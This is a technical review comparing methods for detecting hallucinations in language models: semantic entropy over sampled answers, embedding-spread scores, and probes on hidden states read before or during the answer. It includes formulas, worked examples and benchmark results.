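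## The case for comparing several sampled answers

Token probabilities depend on wording as well as facts, and some services don't provide them. Comparing several answers to the same question avoids both problems. If a model has learned a fact, it puts most of its probability on one meaning, so repeated samples agree even when the wording changes. A guessing model spreads its probability over many candidates, so its samples differ, as when PaLM 2-S placed Benedict in four different states. The comparison uses only the text of the answers, so it requires no labelled examples or access to the model's internals.

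In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this approach to catch what they call confabulations, which are wrong claims that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a different one (G12D) under identical instructions. Farquhar and colleagues argue that looking for disagreement should work on unfamiliar kinds of question, because it doesn't rely on patterns learned from one particular set of errors.

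### Checking an answer against fresh samples

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, was an early detector of this kind. It asks the model the same question several more times and measures how well the responses agree. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to measure agreement. Unigram overlap counts shared words. BERTScore uses a small language model to turn the words into vectors and compares those. The third uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer is riskier the more the samples contradict it.

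The choice of measure for comparing answers matters because word overlap can misjudge whether they agree. "Benedict is in Louisiana" and "Benedict is in Texas" share three of their four words but contradict each other. "It's Paris" and "France's capital" share no words, but both correctly answer a question about where the French government is based.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* the next year. Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over a set of outcomes. Semantic entropy applies this measure to the meanings of a model's sampled answers instead of their exact wordings.

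Farquhar and colleagues first sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1, changing only the random seed, and recorded the token probabilities. They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1 and graded it as the model's best attempt. The graded answer isn't one of the ten samples, so the detector measures the model's uncertainty about the question.

The second step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if, in the context of the question, each entails the other, meaning that whenever one is true the other must be too. As replies to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment because its judgements agreed well with human judgements.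 A smaller model can also do this, and the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) uses the same two-way rule with a different entailment model.

The third step is to add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy. With $P(s \mid x)$ for the probability of answer $s$ to question $x$, and $C_i$ for the groups,

$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} P(s \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} P(s \mid x)}, \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

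Farquhar and colleagues first normalise each answer's log-probability by its length, so that long answers don't count for less. If the service returns no probabilities, a discrete version replaces $P(C_i \mid x)$ with the share of samples in that group.

Suppose ten samples split 6, 3 and 1 over three meanings. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

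The entropy is in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when ten samples all have the same meaning, and $\ln 10$, or 2.30, when all ten have different meanings. An entropy computed over exact wordings would be 2.30 in both cases if no two samples were worded identically.

The grouping step can separate answers that agree. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the question.

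### Results on questions and biographies

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The questions came from five sets: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge from Wikipedia (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), Google searches (NQ-Open) and maths word problems (SVAMP). They took 400 test questions from each and removed any accompanying passage, so the models had to answer from parametric knowledge. These are the average AUROCs over the 30 combinations of model and question set:

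| Detector | Labelled examples it needs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.790 |
| P(True), with the sampled answers shown | Up to 20 in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over exact wordings | None | 0.691 |
| Logistic regression on the final hidden state | A training set | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete version did about as well. The logistic regression got worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage might shrink on larger models.

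An AUROC of 0.790 means the detector ranks the right answer as riskier than the wrong one in about one pair in five. Farquhar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the test also counted consistent errors, which the method isn't meant to catch. They also infer that confabulations are a major share of errors, because the logistic regression could in principle detect other kinds of error and still did worse. This inference is weaker, because the regression had only 400 training examples from each question set and a better-trained classifier might have done better.

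Longer texts need another step, because two accounts of someone's life can cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They extracted 150 factual claims automatically and labelled each true or false by hand. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers computed the discrete entropy over the three new answers and the original claim, then averaged it over the questions. This average ranked the claims better than either asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true or using an adapted P(True). P(True) was slightly more accurate only after the system had rejected the riskiest 20% of claims.

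### Measuring spread without groups

Semantic entropy needs a yes-or-no decision on whether two answers mean the same thing. EigenScore avoids that decision by measuring how far the sampled answers spread in hidden-state space. The detector takes one hidden state from a middle layer for each of $K$ answers and builds a $K \times K$ covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how closely each pair of vectors aligns. The score is the average logarithm of the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how much the vectors extend in each independent direction:

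$$\text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log(\lambda_i + \alpha)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Suppose there are ten vectors, each scaled to length 1, and $\alpha = 0.001$. If the vectors are identical, one eigenvalue is 10 and the other nine are 0, so the score is −6.0. If they are all at right angles to each other, every eigenvalue is 1 and the score is about 0.

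EigenScore requires access to hidden states, but the idea also works with other vectors. Bera and colleagues run the answers through a separate sentence encoder and compute eigenvalues from the resulting vectors.

### Weaker results in 2026

Later tests of semantic entropy have been less favourable. Bera and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on seven question sets, where semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of only 0.595 and their approximations of SelfCheckGPT reached about 0.58. The *Nature* study had used a Mistral model of the same size, so model size doesn't explain the gap. The questions were different, and some suit the method badly, since one set has only yes-or-no answers and another includes many unanswerable questions. Bera and colleagues also graded answers by whether a sentence encoder rated them similar enough to a reference answer, which they acknowledge can misjudge factual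 correctness.

BEACON combines many signals. For each question, the model produces one greedy answer, 25 sampled answers, one answer with step-by-step reasoning, a rephrasing of the question and an answer to that rephrasing. BEACON computes 31 measures from this output, including semantic entropy, the spread of the answers' vectors, and whether the direct answer agrees with the reasoned one. A classifier built from decision trees then turns the measures into a risk score. Fifteen of the measures need only text. The full version scored 0.812.

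That figure probably overstates how well BEACON separates right answers from wrong ones. It comes from pooling all seven sets, and the share of wrong answers differs greatly between them. When Bera and colleagues trained and tested within each set, every score was lower:

| Question set | Wrong answers | AUROC within the set |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 40.5% | 0.751 |
| PopQA (well-known and obscure subjects) | 72.0% | 0.713 |
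| TriviaQA (trivia) | 29.7% | 0.649 |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts) | 85.0% | 0.647 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 81.0% | 0.577 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (includes unanswerable questions) | 84.5% | 0.563 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 27.0% | 0.541 |

A detector could do well on the pooled test by recognising which set a question came from. Scoring every question with its set's error rate would give an AUROC of about 0.78, calculated from the listed set sizes and error rates. Bera and colleagues normalised the measures separately for each set, which removes the simplest clues, but a tree-based classifier may still find others. The listed sizes also add up to 6,017 questions, not the 7,617 they report.

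Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, found an even worse result on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. With five samples per question, semantic entropy tended to give right answers higher risk scores than wrong ones. A simpler measure of agreement, the share of claims two answers have in common, scored 0.638, while the model's self-evaluation scored 0.688. Cherif used only 50 questions from each of three domains, and the hallucination rate varied 37-fold between domains, so differences between domains may have affected these pooled scores too.

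These models are all far smaller than frontier models. Kalai and colleagues provide better evidence about frontier models, since they ran a two-answer check on Gemini 3 Pro using SimpleQA. The check removed a much larger share of the model's wrong answers than of its right ones.

Combining signals can still help when they miss different errors. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses the token probabilities of all the answers already sampled to compute semantic entropy. One version pools token uncertainty across the answers, another chooses its method by how many groups the answers form when sorted by meaning, and a third trains a classifier on both token and semantic signals. Combining them is most useful when the samples agree on a meaning but some important tokens have low probability.

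### Unstable probabilities and unseen answers

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* that semantic entropy relies too heavily on the probabilities of the sampled answers. They build a smooth curve from the probabilities of ten answers, treat it as a state of a simulated quantum system, and calculate how much the system's states would shift under a small disturbance. A large shift means the probability is unstable. The method doesn't change the language model and runs on an ordinary graphics card.

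Each probability $p$ then moves to a new value $p^*$ that depends on its instability $U$:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{\hat{p}}\left\{-\log\left(\hat{p}^2 + (1-\hat{p})^2\right) - \frac{\lambda}{U}\,\text{KL}(\hat{p}\,\|\,p)\right\}$$

The first term is largest at $\hat{p} = 0.5$, where uncertainty is greatest. The second penalises distance from the original value, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. An unstable probability has a large $U$ and a weak penalty, so it moves further towards 0.5. The final score is the quadratic Rényi entropy, $-\log \sum_i P(C_i \mid x)^2$, which gives less weight to rare meanings. The 6, 3 and 1 split scores 0.78 nats by this formula, compared with 0.90 before.

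In their worked example, Vipulanandan and colleagues ask a model which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. Five of ten samples name Saudi Arabia, and the others name Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq. They write that the adjustment gives Saudi Arabia a higher probability, but in their figures that probability falls from 0.888 to 0.859. They also credit the method with lowering the entropy. Converted to nats, the score does fall from 0.52 to 0.30, but this is because they switch to the Rényi formula, which gives 0.23 before the adjustment. The adjustment then raises the score to 0.30, as the equation implies it should. Kuwait and Qatar are also US allies, so some of the spread in answers comes from the question's ambiguity.

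The estimate in this example also depends heavily on the counting method. The 0.52 comes from adding Saudi Arabia's probability five times, once for each sample, which counts its frequency twice. Counting each distinct answer once gives 1.24 nats, and the discrete version gives 1.50.

Vipulanandan and colleagues report that their score matched or beat the other detectors in AUROC across 116 experiments on eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, even when the models' weights were compressed to four bits. They summarise the comparison in win rates, which don't show the size of the improvement. The method needs token probabilities, so it can't run on services that withhold them.

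According to Finance.ua's *Ученые разработали метод, который может научить ИИ говорить «я не знаю»*, a Russian-language report relaying coverage from the website Tech Xplore, the Miami team also estimates the probability of answers that the model could give but hasn't yet. The January paper's method has no such step, although the report and the paper match on the number of experiments and the model families.

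The standard tool for this kind of problem is the Good–Turing estimate, which Kalai and colleagues use for facts that appear only once in training. It estimates the probability that the next sample will give a new answer as the fraction of samples whose answer has occurred exactly once. This is 10% for the 6, 3 and 1 split, and 50% for the oil question, where five names appear once each.

*Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) applies this reasoning to semantic entropy. If a model has 100 equally likely guesses, the true entropy is 4.6 nats, but the entropy measured from ten samples is at most 2.3. The method combines a Good–Turing correction with a measure of how similar the answers are, and it helps most when there are very few samples. However, the correction is also rough with so few samples. Kalai and colleagues cite a bound on the error of the Good–Turing estimate, which at 95% confidence is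 about 0.16 for 1,000 samples. For ten samples it is 1.7, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

### What sampling costs

The main objection to these methods is the extra computation they require. Farquhar and colleagues computed semantic entropy from ten answers on top of the one the user sees, so the model generates about eleven times as much text. Sentence-length answers in their study averaged 96 characters, or roughly 30 tokens, so ten more add about 300 tokens, which is acceptable for many uses. But if a reasoning model writes 2,000 tokens before each answer, ten samples add 20,000.

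Grouping the samples adds more work. If all ten agree, the program compares nine of them with the first in both directions, which takes 18 entailment checks. If all ten differ, it compares every pair in both directions, which takes 90. The questions that most need checking therefore require the most computation. A small entailment model can run these checks with little compute, but with GPT-3.5 each check is another call to a language model. Biographies require still more work. Those in the *Nature* study averaged about seven claims each, so even one question per claim, with three answers each, would require 21 additional answers.

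A service can generate the samples in parallel, so the user doesn't wait for eleven answers in a row. But the entailment checks can't finish until the last sample does, so the service must either delay its answer or show it before the score is ready. This makes the method easier to justify for a medical question than for casual chat.

Several methods reduce the computation that sampling requires. Cherif's routing algorithm chooses a lighter or heavier detector for each question, which cuts computation by a factor of about 1.7 with little loss of quality. Bera and colleagues cut BEACON from 28–30 calls to five, and its pooled AUROC fell only to 0.780, though scoring each question by the error rate of its question set would do at least as well. Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single pass, which avoids sampling after training.

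### Errors that repeat

Sampling can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Ten identical answers have a semantic entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong. According to an MIT News article on overconfident models, repeated sampling measures a model's self-confidence, and even a very capable model can be confidently wrong. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such cases, including misconceptions learned from training data and systematic failures of reasoning.

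Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of the model's uncertainty, but no information about whether its preferred answer is true. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of giving it in all ten samples. If the other 5% goes to a single alternative, the entropy approaches 0.20 nats as the number of samples grows, which is still low.

Bera and colleagues saw this on SQuAD 2.0, where Mistral consistently made up answers to unanswerable questions instead of refusing. The uncertainty signals were close to useless on these questions, and combining all 31 measures raised the AUROC only to 0.563. Adding token probabilities may catch some repeated errors if the model was unsure of a word, but *From Tokens to Semantics* acknowledges that errors a model makes both consistently and confidently remain hard to identify.

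## The case for reading hidden states before the answer begins

If the hidden state at the question's last token already shows whether the model can answer, a system can search the web, pass the question to a larger model or decline before the model starts answering. Semantic entropy requires sampling about ten extra answers to support the same decision.

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, give a reason to expect that hidden states can reveal how much a model knows about a subject before it starts to answer. Earlier research had found that a model gathers many facts about a person or place while it processes the name, and that a simple linear function can often extract them from the hidden state. If the model has learned little about the subject, the hidden state should differ from the one for a subject it knows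 well.

### How to build a probe

A researcher first collects examples by giving the model a few thousand questions with known answers. For each question, the researcher saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, then lets the model answer and grades the answer. Each question $i$ gives a vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

The second step is to fit the probe $p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$. Logistic regression chooses $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to minimise

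$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right] + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises confident mistakes. A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the model answers correctly and 2.30 if it doesn't. The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights can usually separate a few thousand training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

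A simpler method averages the hidden states of the correctly answered questions and those of the wrongly answered ones, then uses the line between the two averages:

$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{right}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the midpoint between the averages. If each hidden state has two numbers, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1) give $\mathbf{w} = (2, 0)$ and a midpoint of (2, 1). A new question at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the "right" side. The second number has no effect because it is the same in both averages.

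The last step is to test the probe on questions it wasn't fitted to, preferably including some from other datasets. Running the probe on a new question takes one multiplication per number in the hidden state, about 4,000 for an 8-billion-parameter model. That model needs roughly eight billion multiplications to generate a single token.

### What each choice changes

How much of the text a probe can draw on depends on which token's hidden state it reads. The state at the end of a person's name reflects the name and whatever came before it. The state at the end of the question can also reflect what the user wants to know about that person. The state at the end of the answer covers the whole text, but by then the model has already written any error.

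The choice of layer matters because early layers have done little of the computation, while the last ones mostly prepare the next token. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, set aside 10,000 trivia questions to choose a layer for each of six open models. Choosing the layer on the test questions will overstate the result. Probe performance levelled off around the middle of the network, and the best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The best layer also depends on the task. On simple arithmetic, the 70B model's probe had an AUROC of 0.835 at layer 76 and 0.979 at layer 32.

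The labels determine what the probe predicts. Right-or-wrong labels need an answer key, while labels for how much sampled answers disagree need only the model's own answers. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' tests, the variety of training questions mattered more than the number. Probes trained on 160 questions gave solid results, and those trained on 2,560 did as well as those trained on the full set of 48,540. Probes trained on trivia generally carried over better to other questions than probes trained on narrow topics such as Olympic medals.

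### From a subject's name to a whole question

KEEN, Gottesman and Geva's 2024 probe, uses only a subject's name to estimate how much a model knows about that subject. They put each name into the sentence "This document describes ..." and averaged the hidden states at the name's last token over three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. They trained the probe to predict the share of questions about the subject that the model answered correctly. The data covered 3,472 subjects with about five questions each, and no subject appeared in both the training and test sets.

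Across six models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, KEEN's estimates correlated at 0.58 to 0.68 with the share of questions about a subject that the model answered correctly. Views of the subject's Wikipedia page correlated at only 0.25 to 0.32. KEEN also predicted the share of true claims in biographies that two models wrote, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.77. Popularity can predict almost as well, since a rescaled page-view count reached 0.65 on the biographies by Vicuna 13B, against 0.66 for KEEN. Further training gave stronger evidence that KEEN measures the model's own knowledge. After Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects, KEEN's scores for those subjects rose, while scores for others tended to fall.

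KEEN gives only one score per subject. Pythia 12B, for example, correctly answered about two-thirds of 12 questions about George Washington, but a score for his name can't show which ones.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues scored whole questions instead. They fitted a difference-of-means probe to trivia questions and tested it, without refitting, on five other sets. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier that used only the question's text, in the form of a vector from an OpenAI embedding model. The text classifier learned from the same trivia questions which ones the model got right, but had no access to its hidden states. These AUROCs are averages over the six models, calculated from the published scores:

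| Test questions | Probe on hidden state | Classifier on question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same kind as in training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School maths problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

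On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe, and a version built from decision trees averaged 0.86. Much of what predicts success on familiar questions is therefore in their wording. The probe generally had the advantage on new kinds of question, where the text classifier did much worse. However, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence ranked arithmetic questions better than its probe did (0.913 against 0.835), and the text classifier beat the probe on medal questions for Qwen 2.5 7B.

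The probe was close to useless on school maths. The models solved only 11% to 44% of these problems, and the researchers did not specifically prompt for reasoning, even with a model trained to reason. These results may therefore be weak evidence about models that write out a full solution before answering.

Some models replied "I don't know" although the prompt pressed them for an answer. The probe scored these questions lower than questions the models got wrong, so the score seems to reflect confidence as well as correctness. This fits earlier work that found internal features for known and unknown entities. But a high score doesn't guarantee a right answer. The probe for Mistral 7B gave one of its highest scores to a question about A. A. Milne's birth year, and the model answered 1892 instead of 1882.

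A probe can also rank questions well without providing a usable cutoff. Ministral 8B's probe had an AUROC of 0.840 on city questions, but it classified only 50% of them correctly with a cutoff chosen on trivia. After training on city questions, it classified 77% correctly.

### Learning to predict disagreement

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. For each training question, they saved the hidden state, sampled ten answers and computed the entropy. They then split the questions into low-entropy and high-entropy groups, choosing the cutoff that made the values within each group as similar as possible, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. Once the probe is trained, a new question requires no sampling. Training also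 requires no answer key, so a developer could use any suitable questions.

The probes predicted high entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, when given the hidden state at the answer's last token. They did only slightly worse when given the state at the question's last token. Some of the highest scores probably came from a shortcut. One dataset, BioASQ, contains many yes-or-no questions, whose answers can have few different meanings, so a probe could do well just by recognising that format.

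Another experiment suggests that the probes track more than format. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, even though the probe's training data contained no such passages.

Kossen and colleagues also used these probes to detect wrong answers. On kinds of questions absent from training, the probes beat ones trained directly on correctness by an average of 2 to 11 points of AUROC, depending on the model and answer length, but didn't match sampling itself. This comparison used the hidden state at the end of the answer, so it doesn't show how well the probes predict errors before the answer begins. Even a probe that predicted disagreement perfectly would miss errors that the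 model repeats in every sample.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception*, estimated confidence from hidden states before and after the answer. They used Google searches (Natural Questions), questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) and a multiple-choice exam (MMLU). The estimates made before the answer were already informative, and those made after it were better. This suggests using the early estimate where speed matters and a slower check where errors are serious.

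A slower check, called C³, rewrites the question in multiple-choice form and adjusts the model's original confidence depending on whether it matches the model's confidence on the new versions. It raised the rate at which models recognised questions they couldn't answer by 5.6% on Natural Questions and 4.9% on HotpotQA.

### Self-assessment without training

All of these probes need training examples, and P(IK), the earlier estimate of whether a model knows the answer, required fine-tuning the whole model. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Internal Confidence that needs no training examples. Its prompt asks the model whether it can answer the question accurately and tells it to reply only "Yes" or "No". The method then calculates a probability, P(Yes), from the logits for the two words, without generating a reply.

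The ordinary P(Yes) comes from the last layer at the last token. But the matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits also works on hidden states from earlier layers, so Chen and colleagues compute a P(Yes) for every layer at each of the last few tokens. On maths problems, they found that the value that best separated solvable from unsolvable questions came from an earlier layer and token. Finding the best position for each task would take labelled data, so they fix the centre at the last layer and last token and average over its neighbourhood:

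$$\text{IC} = \sum_{n}\sum_{l} w_n\, w_l\; P(\text{Yes} \mid \mathbf{h}_n^{(l)}), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha (c-j)^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\alpha (c-k)^2}}$$

Here $n$ counts tokens, $l$ counts layers, $c$ is the position of the centre, and $\alpha = 1$ in all their experiments. The formula gives the last layer 72% of the layer weight, the one before it 27% and the one before that 1%. The same weights apply to tokens. The last two layers at the last two tokens account for about 97% of the score, and the middle of the network contributes almost nothing.

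A question counted as answerable if the model's greedy answer was correct. On maths, a second model also had to approve the reasoning. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Trivia | Science | School maths | Average | Average for ordinary P(Yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, 3.8B | 0.647 | 0.607 | 0.539 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.687 | 0.581 | 0.657 | 0.642 | 0.555 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.609 |

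The averaging helped the two larger models but not the smallest. The maths scores are less impressive than they look, because summing each question token's improbability under the model worked about as well for the larger models and far better for Phi-3, with scores of 0.636, 0.661 and 0.664. That sum tends to grow with the length of the problem, so length alone may explain much of the result.

The scores were also poorly calibrated on trivia, where confidence and accuracy differed by an average of about 25 points for Llama and 27 for Qwen. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, ordinary P(Yes) had AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.43, so it tended to be higher on questions the models got wrong. Internal Confidence reached 0.56 to 0.63 there, but only after Chen and colleagues used 100 labelled questions to move the centre to an earlier layer.

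The main advantage is speed. On school maths with Qwen, Internal Confidence took 0.3 seconds per question, while methods that need one or more answers took 10 to 181 seconds. Chen and colleagues say it also had the best AUROC, but they report an AUROC of 0.685 for the probability of the full answer. That probability scored 0.769 on trivia, against 0.719 for Internal Confidence, and 0.703 on science, against 0.626. They list as a limitation that methods using the answer still do better.

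Reading hidden states before the answer begins saves time when a low score leads the system to skip an answer it would have discarded. If the system answers anyway, it has to generate the answer whichever detector it uses, and doing so also produces the token probabilities. Internal Confidence then adds a little work, because the model must process the question again without the yes-or-no instruction.

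Chen and colleagues tested two such uses on trivia. In the first, Phi-3 answered from its parametric knowledge when Internal Confidence was above a threshold and otherwise received web search results. In the second, called model cascading, Phi-3 passed low-confidence questions to Llama 3.1 8B. Raising the threshold sends more questions to the search engine or larger model, which costs more but generally improves accuracy. In both cases, they found thresholds that reduced cost while preserving overall performance. They plot the savings as curves but give no overall percentage. As a hypothetical example, if a searched answer costs three times as much as a direct one and the detector sends 60% of questions to search, the average cost is 2.2 units, compared with 3 for searching every time.

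### Models that also read images

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to eight open models that answer questions about images, using 10,000 image-and-question pairs from six benchmarks. GPT-4 labelled an answer as a hallucination if it invented objects, contradicted the reference answer or gave entirely incorrect information. These labels matched the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of a 200-answer sample. The probes were small neural networks with three hidden layers, so they could detect patterns that a linear probe would miss.

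The researchers compared three places to read from. Features from the image encoder, before any contact with the language model, gave an average AUROC of 0.69, as did the language model's final-layer state at the last image token. Its final-layer state at the last question token, which can combine the image and the question, gave 0.87. At that token, the probe scored between 0.90 and 0.93 on seven of the eight models and 0.61 on FastVLM-7B. Running the probe took 10 to 15 milliseconds, which they reported as under 1% of the time to generate a 100-token answer.

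As in BEACON's pooled test, recognising the type of question could raise these scores, because the hallucination rate ranged from 6% to 47% between subject areas. All eight scores within subject areas were below the pooled average, which supports this suspicion. The score was 0.863 for questions about attributes such as colour, but 0.694 for questions about celebrities, landmarks and general knowledge, which are closest to a test of parametric knowledge. For questions about video and the order of events, it was 0.456, slightly worse than guessing.

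### Errors that arise during the answer

A score computed from the question alone is the same whatever answer the model then writes. Suppose a model samples its answers and has a 70% chance of being right on every question in a test. Even if the hidden state reflected that 70% perfectly, a detector that reads it would have an AUROC of 0.5, because it would give correct and incorrect answers the same score.

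This limit matters more for long answers. A model that can solve a maths problem may still slip in the fourth line of its working, and every later line then builds on the mistake. A low score before the model writes a biography could indicate that the subject is obscure, but not which claim will be false. Catching these errors requires a detector that runs while the model writes.

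## The case for reading hidden states while the answer is written

A model answering a question about a court case may name the right defendant and court but invent the date of the arrest. To show which part to doubt, a detector has to score each token or short stretch of text. The model already computes a hidden state for every token it writes, so a probe can compute these scores from the hidden states without extra sampling.

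### From supplied statements to the model's own answers

Azaria and Mitchell introduced an early method of this kind, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), in 2023. As *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes it, they wrote true and false statements on various topics, fed them to a language model one at a time, and recorded the hidden state at a chosen layer. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that they used OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, which have 32 layers each. They trained separate classifiers on layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32, using a small neural network with three hidden layers. They trained each classifier on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning facts about one subject.

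The classifiers were highly accurate on supplied statements, although they failed on negated sentences. But a model's own mistakes tend to be harder to catch. According to *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the middle-to-late layers were the most informative. The paper still treats SAPLMA as representative of methods that use hidden states.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested probes on models' own answers. They used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. The ten datasets included trivia, film roles, maths, common-sense reasoning and the sentiment of film reviews. The models answered freely, with greedy decoding. The researchers fitted logistic regression probes at every layer and at many positions in the text.

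The position made a large difference. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the exact answer is "Hartford". Orgad and colleagues define the exact answer tokens as those that would change whether the answer is correct if someone altered them. Probes worked well immediately after the question, got worse as the answer went on, and were at their best on the exact answer. They improved again towards the end of the text, but not to the same level. These are the AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models:

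| Model and task | End of question | End of answer | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, pronouns | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B, pronouns | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The pronoun task asks which of two people "he" or "she" refers to, in sentences that may lead the model to rely on gender stereotypes. The gain from reading the exact answer was large on maths for both models, but only 0.02 on trivia for Llama. For the two base models, the lowest token probability within the exact answer did about as well as the probe on trivia.

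This method doesn't run while the answer is being written. For open questions, the program first searches the finished response for the known correct answer. If it isn't there, a second language model reads the response and extracts the exact answer, in up to five tries. The researchers dropped any question for which this failed. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) instead has the detector learn which tokens to use. Each training answer has only one label, right or wrong. The detector learns to pick out the tokens in wrong answers that best reveal the error and the tokens in right answers that look most like errors. It learns to select tokens and classify answers at the same time.

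### Kinds of error, and right answers the model rarely gives

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether a probe can identify the kind of error a model is making. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1 and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to predict each question's pattern from the model's hidden states during a single greedy answer.

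| Pattern over 30 samples | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
| Declines at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Right and wrong answers about equally common | 0.61–0.68 |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |

The probes were worst at recognising errors that a model repeats, which sampling also misses. But these scores measure how well a probe separates one pattern from all the others, so a probe could also score badly by confusing repeated errors with other kinds of error.

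Another experiment used the probe to select whichever of the 30 answers had the highest predicted probability of being correct. For Mistral 7B Instruct, this gave higher accuracy than greedy decoding on trivia, maths and pronouns. The gain was small on questions the model usually got right. It reached 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model was usually wrong, gave right and wrong answers about equally often, or gave many different answers.

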